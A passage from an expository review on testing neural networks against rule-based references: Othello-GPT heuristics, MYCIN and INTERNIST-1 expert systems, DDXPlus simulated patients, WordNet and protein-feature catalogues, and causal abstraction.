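The paper's summary reports a five- to tenfold stronger effect, but this applies only to large drops, which were uncommon. The average drop was twice as large. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even with the neurons that supposedly detect it turned off. Singh and colleagues accept that other mechanisms must be involved. The trees are also too short for some rules. For example, a move that traps three discs depends on five squares: the empty one, the three that hold the trapped discs and the one that holds the disc at the far end.

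### Many local rules instead of one algorithm

The program that supplies the reference answers replays the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT has too few layers to do the same. Which discs a move flips depends on the board left by the previous move, so, as Nanda and colleagues note, the network would need about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and it has eight. It can compute the same board as the program, but it has to use a different method.

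Othello-GPT seems to use many local rules. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron that earlier researchers found in layer 1. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, this neuron pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because the disc on A4 may have captured the discs next to it. But if the move captured only along a column or diagonal, B4 may still belong to the other side, and other neurons have to outweigh the mistake. The rule also applies to just one part of the board, so the network needs other rules for the same situation elsewhere. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, cites two earlier studies that also concluded that Othello-GPT relies mostly on local heuristics and not on one coherent algorithm. This is the best current explanation, but more than half of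 the neurons in layer 5 still have no good short rule, so the network may also use a more compact algorithm alongside the heuristics.

Zhang asked whether sparse features follow rules more closely than neurons do. Zhang studied a smaller transformer trained on 6 × 6 Othello, whose top predictions were legal 99.62% of the time, and trained two kinds of sparse replacement for it: sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations, and *transcoders*, which replace an MLP layer with a sparse version. With these in place, the network's accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, so poor training of the replacements was unlikely to be the reason if a feature had no clear meaning.

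Decision trees then predicted when each feature was on. In the first layer, 58.1% of the transcoder features had a tree with an F1 score above 0.99, but in layer 5 only 1.8% did. For the autoencoders, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Zhang takes this to mean that deeper layers form more complex representations. The hand-made list of game properties given to the trees also partly explains the low scores. Zhang compared single trees with a more powerful method that combines many trees, and found that 13 to 20% of features depend on something the list does not capture well. A single tree was adequate for more than 70% of features, evidently by a lower standard than 0.99.

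According to Zhang, these near-perfect scores show that raw neurons are hard to describe because each one mixes several meanings, which sparse features separate. This is plausible, but the comparison with Singh and colleagues doesn't isolate that cause. Their trees had to predict how strongly a neuron was active, while Zhang's had to predict only whether a feature was on, and the networks and boards also differed. The studies also differ on depth: Singh and colleagues found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6, while Zhang's features became less rule-like towards the end of the network. These findings may be compatible, since Singh and colleagues left out their network's final layer, which they say simple rules do not explain well.

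### Do the results carry over to language models?

Researchers grade autoencoders on board games to find designs that will also work on language models, where no program can list the right features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer. One reason for doubt is that sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts when a network has to represent more of them than its activations have dimensions. Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions for a board with only 192 possible square states, so it may not need to crowd its concepts together as much as a language model does.

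The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The Matryoshka design trains small sets of features inside larger ones, so that general features remain useful on their own. In an ordinary autoencoder, a general feature can fail to activate whenever a more specific one is active. For example, a punctuation feature may not activate on commas because commas have their own feature. The Matryoshka design reduced this problem on the language model Gemma-2-2B. On the chess network, its best coverage and reconstruction scores were about the same as those of older designs, and it did slightly worse with more than about 150 active features, so the chess scores alone gave no reason to choose it.

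This doesn't contradict the large differences that Cao and colleagues found in Othello, because they compared designs at a similar, fairly high number of active features, not each design at its best. It suggests that the ranking of designs depends on the setting. The chess network has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active features are a much larger share of its capacity than they would be of Gemma's. The two chess scores also do not directly measure whether a design keeps general features alongside specific ones, which was the new design's main advantage.

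One result from the board games does recur in language models, where autoencoders can also fail to beat simpler methods, as they did in Zhong and colleagues' tests with hidden decision rules. In the board games, probes were better than autoencoders for reading and editing the board. But the probes had labels for exactly the properties being tested, and researchers don't have those labels when they don't know what to look for.

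## Can medical expert systems serve as reference answers?

Medical expert systems contain thousands of explicit links between findings and diseases, so researchers could use them to check whether a diagnostic network relies on the findings that doctors consider relevant. However, no program can identify a patient's diseases without error, as a short program can report every disc in an Othello game by replaying the moves. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, two systems from the 1970s, store these links in different ways, which affects how useful each is as a reference.

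### How MYCIN adds up evidence

Most of MYCIN's rules attach a *certainty factor* to their conclusion, such as the 0.6 for bacteroides in RULE036. A positive factor raises belief in the conclusion and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a physician is sure that an organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, but gives only 0.8 for "anaerobic". MYCIN then calculates as follows:

1. A rule is only as certain as its least certain condition, which here is 0.8. RULE036 therefore contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
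2. Suppose a second rule also supports bacteroides, with 0.4. Two positive factors X and Y combine to X + Y − XY, which gives 0.48 + 0.4 − 0.192 = 0.688.
3. Suppose a third rule counts against bacteroides, with −0.3. Factors with opposite signs combine to (X + Y)/(1 − the smaller of their sizes), which gives 0.388/0.7, or about 0.55.

MYCIN treats a conclusion as unknown unless its factor exceeds 0.2.

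The formula in step 3 dates from about 1977. Before then, MYCIN subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in a book on the MYCIN project, gives an example in which eight or nine rules support a conclusion with a combined factor of 0.999 and one rule opposes it with 0.8. The old formula gave 0.199, so MYCIN dropped the conclusion, while the new one gives more than 0.99. Because the same rules and patient can give different results, a researcher who uses MYCIN as a reference has to specify the formula as well as the rules.

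### Certainty factors are not probabilities

MYCIN's designers originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis beforehand and P(h|e) its probability given the evidence, the factor is

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that MYCIN's certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, the first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while the second's is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A network that outputs accurate probabilities would therefore rank these hypotheses in the opposite order from MYCIN.

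*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition is also inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN uses to combine factors. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives a definition that fits the formula for combining rules. It uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For supporting evidence, the factor is (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a λ of 2.5.

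The two definitions give very different probabilities. If bacteroides has a probability of 10% beforehand, a certainty factor of 0.6 raises it to 10% + 0.6 × 90% = 64% under the original definition. Under Heckerman's definition, the odds go from 1:9 to 2.5:9, which is a probability of only about 22%. A researcher therefore has to decide what the 0.6 means before checking whether a network's probabilities match RULE036.

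Neither definition captures everything the physicians put into these numbers. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most factors mix probability with harms and benefits. One rule, for example, gives extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A network trained only to predict which organism is present should give *Pseudomonas* less weight than MYCIN does.

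MYCIN can also count the same evidence twice. Heckerman's example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. If all the reports come from one source, they are only slightly stronger evidence than one report, but certainty factors combine in the same way whether or not the sources are independent. Two medical findings that usually occur together cause the same problem if they appear in separate rules. A network trained on real patients might learn to count them once, and would then look too cautious compared with the rules. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and MYCIN's developer, Edward Shortliffe, reviews these limitations and recommends belief networks instead, which are based on probability theory.

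These flaws had little effect on MYCIN's advice. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 (and the corresponding negative values), the list of likely organisms changed in five cases, but the treatment changed in only one. With only 0, 1/2 and 1, the treatment changed in three. One reason is that a single drug often works against many organisms. This robustness makes MYCIN a worse reference, because a network could match nearly all of its prescriptions without having learned anything like its certainty factors.

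### The experts disagreed with MYCIN and with one another

MYCIN's developers had trouble establishing how good its advice was. In a first evaluation, on blood infections, the specialists knew which advice came from the program, and they disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a second test on ten difficult cases of meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

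The evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the student. The best faculty member got 62.5%, which is two fewer acceptable ratings out of 80 than MYCIN, so the test shows that MYCIN was in the same range as the best specialists but not that it was better.

MYCIN's 65% acceptability rating is still low for an answer key. A network that copied MYCIN perfectly would give advice the evaluators would consider unacceptable about a third of the time on similar cases. Replacing MYCIN with one of the specialists would not help, since they did no better. In one case, four evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones.

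They also checked, more objectively, whether each treatment would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. MYCIN's prescriptions passed in all ten cases, as did the actual treatments and those of three faculty specialists. One of these three had the lowest rating of the five faculty members, at 42.5%. This standard is more lenient because it ignores overprescribing and the other organisms a doctor had to consider at the time.

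Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to its up-to-date rules. Some of its dosage advice was newer than any textbook, and in one case it recommended a drug combination found only in recent issues of specialty journals. That advantage disappears once people stop updating the rules, so a network trained on recent records may differ from MYCIN because medicine has changed.

### INTERNIST-1 and its links in both directions

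INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered internal medicine in general, and its successor was called QMR. Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from the experts*, describe how a later version works. Its knowledge base links diseases to findings, which include symptoms, lab results and medical history. Physicians scored three things from 1 to 5:

- *Evoking strength* is how strongly a finding suggests a disease. A history of alcoholism strongly suggests alcoholic hepatitis, while fever hardly does, because so many diseases cause it.
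- *Frequency* is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Fever is common in alcoholic hepatitis, so its frequency is high.
- *Import* is how much a finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. Chest pain has a higher import than a headache.

The program converts evoking strengths of 1 to 5 into 1, 10, 20, 40 and 80 points, and the other two scores into 1, 4, 7, 15 and 30. Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism (evoking strength 4), a fever (evoking strength 1) and chest pain, but no jaundice. Alcoholic hepatitis gets 40 + 1 points for the first two findings. If jaundice has a frequency of 4, its absence costs 15 points, and if chest pain has an import of 4 and the disease does not explain it, that costs another 15. The total is 11, which the program compares with the totals for other diseases. (There is also a bonus for diseases that the patient has a history of.)

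Evoking strength measures how strongly a finding suggests a disease, as MYCIN's rules do, while frequency measures how often the disease causes the finding. Heckerman notes that physicians prefer to estimate frequencies. How often hepatitis causes fever is a fairly stable property of hepatitis, but how strongly fever suggests hepatitis also depends on how common the other causes of fever are. Frequencies are also useful as a reference because a program can use them to generate simulated patients.

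### Training a network on invented patients

Ravuri and colleagues used a simulator of this kind. It picks a disease, then draws the patient's age, sex and risk factors according to their frequencies. It then goes through the other findings from the most to the least frequent, including or omitting each at random. It rules out impossible combinations and favours findings that tend to occur together, such as fever and chills. The simulator assumes a *closed world*, in which no diseases or findings exist outside the knowledge base.

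They generated 400,000 cases of 250 diseases and trained neural networks on about 80% of them to name the disease. They compared the networks with the expert system and with a probability calculation based on the same frequencies. The table gives the share of new simulated cases in which each method's first choice was right.

| Method | Cases with lab results | Cases without lab results |
|---|---|---|
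| Expert system | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Probability calculation | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Network trained with lab results | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Network trained without lab results | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The network's 0.92 against the expert system's 0.71 shows that the network learned the simulated world very well, but not that it would be a better diagnostician. The right answer in this test is the disease that the simulator started from, and the network learned from about 320,000 examples of how the simulator works. According to Ravuri and colleagues, the simulator uses only the frequencies, so the evoking strengths and imports, which contain much of the physicians' judgement, can only hurt the expert system here. The expert system also subtracts points for missing expected findings, which may include lab tests that nobody has done.

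The third row resembles the result for Bench-Capon's welfare networks, which could ignore two conditions because the others nearly always decided the case. A network got 99% of cases right with lab results but only 58% without them, although the probability calculation shows that the remaining findings are enough to get at least 82% right. The network had probably learned to rely on the lab results and ignored much of what the knowledge base contains about symptoms, but the unfamiliar format of the cases may also have lowered its accuracy.

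Ravuri and colleagues also added records of real intensive-care patients with seven diseases to the training data. The network's first choice was right for 63% of new patients of this kind, and its first three choices included the right disease for 90%. They attribute the errors to the labels, because these patients often have several conditions and the researchers had to choose one per patient by a rule of thumb. As evidence, they report 99% accuracy with only two diseases, premature birth and subdural haematoma (bleeding around the brain). However, the knowledge base otherwise covers only adult diseases, so a premature baby should be easy to recognise even with poor labels.

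### What DDXPlus records about each patient

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known public collection of simulated patients. It is based on a commercial knowledge base compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers and reviewed by doctors. *DDXPlus* uses the part about coughs, sore throats and breathing problems, which covers 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 *antecedents* (facts about medical history and risk factors). *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark that builds on this work, reports 1,292,579 simulated patients in the *DDXPlus* collection.

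For each patient, the researchers drew an age, a sex and any recent travel, then a disease, then the symptoms and antecedents. They gave all of this to a rule-based diagnostic program that a telemedicine company had used with real patients. The program returned a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings, with a probability for each.

A DDXPlus record gives the disease that caused the symptoms, a complete list of the patient's symptoms, and an expert system's ranking of the possible diseases based on the same information. These are rarely available for a real patient. Because the list is complete, a symptom missing from it is absent, whereas one missing from a transcript of a real consultation may not have been discussed. The ranking is useful because the findings often fit several diseases. If a network names the wrong disease but ranks the candidates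 as the expert system does, its mistake is reasonable, and researchers can distinguish it from a failure to take the symptoms into account.

### Gaps in the knowledge base become gaps in the patients

The simulated patients also differ from real ones in ways that could make a good doctor score badly. Fansi Tchango and colleagues kept the rate of every disease between 10% and 100%, because otherwise three common conditions would have made up more than half of the patients and rare diseases would hardly have appeared. Suppose a common disease has a real rate of 100% and a rare one 0.1%, and a patient's symptoms are 20 times as likely with the rare one. At the real rates, the common disease is still 50 times as likely as the rare one. In the simulated data, the rare disease's rate is raised to 10%, which makes it twice as likely as the common one. A model that used the real rates would choose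 the common disease and usually be marked wrong.

The symptoms are unrealistic too, because the simulator draws each one independently, given the disease and the patient's age and sex, unless the knowledge base specifies a connection. If half of real patients with a disease have both of two symptoms and the other half have neither, then a quarter of simulated patients with that disease will have both, a quarter will have neither, and half will have only one, which never happens in real patients.

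The researchers also discarded every patient whose actual disease was missing from the program's differential diagnosis. This removed the program's worst failures, so the remaining cases can't show whether a network would have done better on those patients. They also removed diseases outside the chosen 49 from each differential, on average 1.78 diseases with a combined probability of 10%.

Finally, each patient has exactly one disease. *CLIMB* tests diagnosis of several diseases at once, so it had to combine records to create patients with more than one. It stresses that the differential diagnosis lists alternative explanations, not diseases that the patient has at the same time.

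### Little work has looked inside medical models

No published study appears to have compared the internals of a medical language model with MYCIN's rules, QMR's links or the knowledge base behind DDXPlus. Researchers often use DDXPlus's simulated patients to grade models' answers. *H-DDx* (2025), for example, tests differential diagnosis on 730 DDXPlus cases. Ravuri and colleagues varied which kinds of findings their network received, which gives some evidence of what it depends on, but did not examine its activations.

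DDXPlus would allow a more exact test than most medical data because its symptoms are artificially independent. Suppose wheezing occurs in 60% of simulated patients with disease A and 12% of those with disease B, all of the same age and sex. Adding wheezing to a record should multiply the odds of A against B by five, whatever other symptoms the patient has. The knowledge base is proprietary, but researchers could estimate these percentages from the dataset's more than one million records. They could then check whether a network's odds shift by the right factor. They could also train a probe to find where the network represents wheezing, and intervene on those activations to see whether the odds shift by the same amount. Symptoms with a specified connection would need separate treatment, and the discarded patients would distort some of the ratios.

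This would work only for a network trained on DDXPlus. A general language model has learned about wheezing from medical texts, and if its odds shift by a factor of three, that may be closer to the truth about real patients than the shift in DDXPlus.

### Disagreeing with doctors can be right

Current systems can do much better than individual physicians on some tests of diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) evaluates MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored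 80% and physicians 47%. The study did not include teams of specialists or measure whether patients would have fared better.

A system like this isn't necessarily wrong when it departs from a rule that physicians wrote. The journal's cases can settle such disagreements because each has a diagnosis that is independent of both the system and the physicians in the test. Yu and colleagues had a similar check in the organisms that doctors eventually identified. Certainty factors and evoking strengths have no such independent check, so a mismatch with one is a reason to look at what happened to real patients with that combination of findings.

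## Do curated catalogues of facts work as references for language and biology models?

A curated catalogue records only which things exist and how they are related, whereas a medical expert system links findings to diseases so that a program can reach a diagnosis. SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical terms, lists viral pneumonia as a kind of pneumonia but has no procedure for deciding whether a patient has it. WordNet catalogues English words, Wikidata catalogues general facts, and ConceptNet catalogues everyday knowledge, such as what people use a knife for. In biology, Swiss-Prot describes proteins, and the Gene Ontology supplies standard terms for what genes and proteins do.

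Researchers can therefore use a catalogue to test whether a network reproduces the recorded facts or represents the recorded categories, but they can't use it to check the network's mechanism, because a catalogue doesn't contain one to compare. Missing entries are also ambiguous. A protein without a label may lack the property, or nobody may have looked for it. There is no such ambiguity in Othello, where replaying the game with a program shows which squares are empty.

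The simplest test is to turn a Wikidata entry into an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of France is", and check how a language model completes it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because it might answer correctly if the sentence were worded differently. ConceptNet is harder to use this way because questions based on it often have several good answers, and it may list only some of them. Both tests use only the model's outputs, while the work on WordNet is about how a model represents words.

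### The WordNet hierarchy in language models

WordNet groups synonyms and links each group to a more general one. For example, owls come under birds, birds under animals, and animals under organisms. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for this hierarchy in the language model Gemma-2B. The model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and in its last step it uses these vectors to calculate how likely each word or fragment is to come next.

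The researchers chose 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%, using a score that should be about 1 for members and 0 for other words. For the nouns, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0.

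Their theory also predicts that the difference between a category and its parent, such as "mammal minus animal", is at right angles to the parent's vector, so making "animal" more likely should favour neither mammals nor birds. The angles in Gemma were close to this prediction.

However, right angles are easy to get. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reports the same pattern for joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, for nonsense categories made of unrelated words, and for word vectors that had never been trained. One cause is that Park and colleagues' method first rescales the vectors to make them as uncorrelated as possible. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Put any three words *a*, *b* and *c* into a made-up category and represent it by their average, *v*. Then *v* · *a* = 1/3 and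 *v* · *v* = 3/9 = 1/3, so

*v* · (*a* − *v*) = 0.

The predicted right angle appears even though the category is meaningless. (The critique adds the three vectors, which gives −2, but its argument works if they are averaged.) Gemma's roughly 256,000 vocabulary vectors cannot all be exactly at right angles in 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that many dimensions nearly are.

Park and colleagues ran controls that address part of this objection. The calculation above works because the child's word is also one of the words that define the parent. When they drew a separate 70% sample for each category, the shuffled vectors no longer produced right angles, but the real ones still did. This contrast and the scores of the held-out words are better evidence than the right angles themselves.

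They also calculated the effect of adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". This typically multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 and hardly changes the average odds of a reptile word over a mammal word. But the calculation involves only the model's last step, so it does not test whether earlier layers use the hierarchy.

Even a real match with WordNet may simply reflect which words appear together in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, confirmed that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear together in text. Their fitted curve puts words one step apart in the hierarchy together about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, and words two steps apart about 1.2 times. They proved that, under simple assumptions, this pattern alone makes word vectors separate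 broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this order both in Gemma and in word2vec, an older and much simpler method based on word co-occurrence. Vectors built from the fitted curve also reproduced the near-right angles. So WordNet describes the arrangement of Gemma's words fairly well, but the model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce that arrangement.

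### From activations to a justification

An *ontology* can add definitions to a catalogue so that a program can draw conclusions from the entries. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) wrote one for simple pictures of trains. For example, it defines a passenger car as a wagon with a circle inside, and a freight train as one with at least two wagons containing other shapes. They trained three networks to recognise one type of train each, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. One of the types, type B, covers passenger trains and long freight trains. The networks learned only from the type labels, not from the ontology.

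The researchers then trained small probes, called "mapping networks", to read 11 of the ontology's concepts from each network's activations. Concepts that help to define a network's train type were usually the easiest to read. None of the train types depends on open-roofed wagons, and the probes could not detect them in any network. One network represented long trains although its type does not depend on them, because most of its examples happened to be long. When labelled pictures were scarce, the probes usually did better than networks trained directly on the pictures, so these concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the pixels.

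A reasoning program combined the readings with the definitions. For example, if the mapping networks detect that a train is long and that it is a freight train, the program uses the rule about long freight trains to justify "type B". The researchers tested 1,000 pictures for each network, and all the justifications were correct for 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of the pictures.

"Correct" here means that the concepts were true of the picture, not that the network relied on them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, calling the justifications plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its answer. They covered parts of the pictures and found that the mapping networks responded to the right wagons, but they did not alter activations to see whether the original network's answer changed.

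### Scoring protein features against Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the protein language model ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden amino acids in known chains. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2. They compared the 10,240 features in each layer with 433 Swiss-Prot labels, including binding sites and *domains*, which are sections of a protein with a characteristic structure or function.

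Simon and Zou scored the matches by precision and recall, as Karvonen and colleagues did for board games, but had to redefine recall. One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Across 45 test proteins, it is active on 90 amino acids, all inside these domains, so its precision is 1. The domains contain roughly 8,200 amino acids, so the usual recall is 90/8,200 = 0.011, and the F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.011/1.011, or about 0.02. They instead defined recall as the share of domains in which the feature is active at least once. This is 45 out of 45, so recall and F1 are both 1.

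The new measure is fairer to very specific features, but a feature needs to activate on only one amino acid to get credit for a whole domain. A high score therefore means the feature reliably marks something inside the domain, but that something may be much narrower than the label.

In the best layer, 2,548 features scored above 0.5 for at least one label, compared with at most 46 of a layer's 320 original neurons. There are 32 times as many features as neurons, so the gap is smaller in proportion (25% against 14%). But the features also covered more labels, up to 143 compared with up to 15 for the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applies similar scores to a DNA model, using a catalogue of the sites where regulatory proteins attach as the reference.

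Researchers can also use the Gene Ontology to grade a model's outputs. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a language model to predict protein structures and then to name a protein's Gene Ontology terms. Its average F1 score, weighted toward more informative terms, was 0.683. The score dropped to 0.508 on proteins less than 50% identical to any in the training set, so some of the agreement with the catalogue may come from memorized labels of similar proteins.

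### How many matches are luck?

Simon and Zou tried five activation thresholds for each pair of feature and label, which gives 10,240 × 433 × 5, or about 22 million scores per layer. Some of these will be high by chance, so they selected pairs on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 on another 25,000. They also repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the copy's features matched a biological label, although hundreds matched a particular type of amino acid, which is already visible in the input.

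Another approach is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported matches that are due to chance. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, with the Gene Ontology and four other databases. With the rate limited to 5%, 43,241 of 82,525 features (52.4%) had at least one significant match.

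A statistically significant match can still describe a feature poorly. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) tests whether the local shape of the protein chain predicts where a feature is active, which provides a second reference for features that no database explains. In layer 4 of ESM-2, shape was a significant predictor for 93% of features, compared with 61% for location-specific labels from the InterPro database. But on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect prediction is 1, 82% of the shape matches scored below 0.3 and only 6% scored above 0.6.

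Their test for significance may also be too easy to pass. It shuffles a feature's active positions within each protein one at a time, but real activity often comes in continuous stretches, as labels do. One of Simon and Zou's features, for example, is active on a span of 80 amino acids. Suppose a feature is active on 10 neighbouring amino acids in a protein of 200, and a label also covers 10 neighbouring ones. The chance of a perfect overlap is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ if the active positions are scattered at random, but 1 in 191 if they stay together and land in a random place. Moving whole stretches would therefore be a stricter control.

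Published figures may also describe only the best of many candidates. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 51% of the attention in protein models goes to binding sites, against a background rate of 4.8%. The background rate makes the figure meaningful, but the 51% comes from the most favourable attention head, so a fair comparison would use the best head in a model with shuffled weights.

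### When a feature has no entry

Swiss-Prot labels account for less than 20% of Simon and Zou's features across all layers. The others could be artefacts of the autoencoder, patterns that only ESM-2 uses, or real properties that curators have not recorded. Catalogues do have gaps. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the ELM database contained only about 350 motifs (short functional patterns) in 2025, because identifying them by experiment takes a lot of work. Such gaps also make good features score worse, since a correct activation on an unlabelled protein counts as a false positive.

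Simon and Zou investigated some of these false alarms. One feature marks a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. Of the proteins that activated it strongly, only one lacked the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro lists the motif for that protein. For a second feature, InterPro lists a domain called peptidase S1 that was missing from Swiss-Prot. InterPro therefore confirms both omissions, but it is another database, not an experiment, and its entries show only that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein. A third feature suggested unrecorded binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou say these still need to be validated.

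The two confirmed cases involve features that already matched a label on other proteins. They show that a feature can help complete a known category, but they do not help identify a feature that matches no label. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* widens the search to more than 20 annotation sources and compares the structures of the regions where a feature is active. This can reveal that a feature is more specific than any database entry. For example, Setlur and colleagues found four features with the same InterPro label that were active in different parts of the domain.

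Language models can describe features that no catalogue covers. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions of 1,200 features and then use them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation with the actual values was 0.72. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) later used GPT-5 to describe all 16,384 features of a larger protein model. But a language model can also write a plausible description of noise, so having a description for every feature is not evidence that every feature means something, and predictions on new proteins are a better test.

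*ProtSAE* (2025) uses the annotations while training the autoencoder, so fewer features go unmatched. This may produce more useful features, but a match with the same annotations is no longer an independent check.

Interventions can show whether a feature matters to the model, whatever the catalogue contains. Simon and Zou tested features that respond to glycine (an amino acid) at every third position. When they strengthened one of these features at a single glycine, ESM-2 also became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Strengthening general glycine features changed the predictions only at that position. So the periodic features are not mere artefacts of the autoencoder, but a pattern that ESM-2 uses may have no function in the cell.

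Only laboratory evidence can settle whether a feature with no known function reflects a real biological mechanism. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat such features, when they are useful for prediction, as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* describes a way to test these hypotheses, although it uses features that already have labels. Mutations that silence a feature at more positions are associated with a greater loss of protein function in laboratory measurements, which were not used to train the features. If silencing an unlabelled feature also predicted a loss of function, the feature would probably reflect something real, but biologists would still have to find out what it does.

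## Can a network match the rules and compute something else?

Steging and colleagues trained networks on all 1,024 possible tort cases, and the networks decided those cases perfectly or very nearly perfectly. A lookup table would have done just as well, so even complete agreement with a reference doesn't show how a network gets its answers.

A network can change how it computes its answers while still getting the training examples right. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a study of networks learning a simple kind of arithmetic. The networks first memorised the training examples, then formed a circuit that calculates the answers, and finally went through a "cleanup" phase.

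### Which rule does a system follow?

Philosophers discussed a similar problem about human speakers. Noam Chomsky explained speech by grammatical rules that people know but cannot state. In 1970, W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker follows when many sets of rules fit the same speech. Davies's answer, which Budding applies to language models, is that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the cases that the rule treats alike have a common cause inside the system.

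Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower goes through the same internal state. In another, the network has memorised each sentence separately. Both versions give the same answers, but changing the shared state in the first changes the answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, while a change in the second affects only one sentence.

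In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged, which Budding takes as preliminary evidence of a common cause. But Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not establish where the model stores a fact.

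Davies himself thought that neural networks could not have tacit knowledge. The word "coffee" produces different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared property that could set off the same process each time. Budding replies that similar activations are enough. We would need experiments to tell whether they are enough in a particular network.

### Swapping parts between two inputs

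*Causal abstraction* extends the idea of a common cause to a program with several steps. A researcher pairs each variable of the program with a part of the network, then runs the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. During the base run, the researcher replaces the activations of one paired part with those from the source run. The researcher then makes the same swap in the program, giving the matching variable its value from the source run. If the network and the program compute the same thing, their outputs should agree.

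Suppose the rule is that a rod-shaped, anaerobic organism is bacteroides. The base input is a rod that tolerates oxygen, and the source input is a round, anaerobic organism. The answer is "no" for both. Replacing the base's oxygen value with the source's gives an anaerobic rod, so the program answers "yes". Neither original run contains a "yes" to copy, so the network can give that answer only if the swapped activations carry the oxygen value separately from shape.

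The score for this test is called *interchange intervention accuracy*:

score = (pairs of inputs on which the outputs agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

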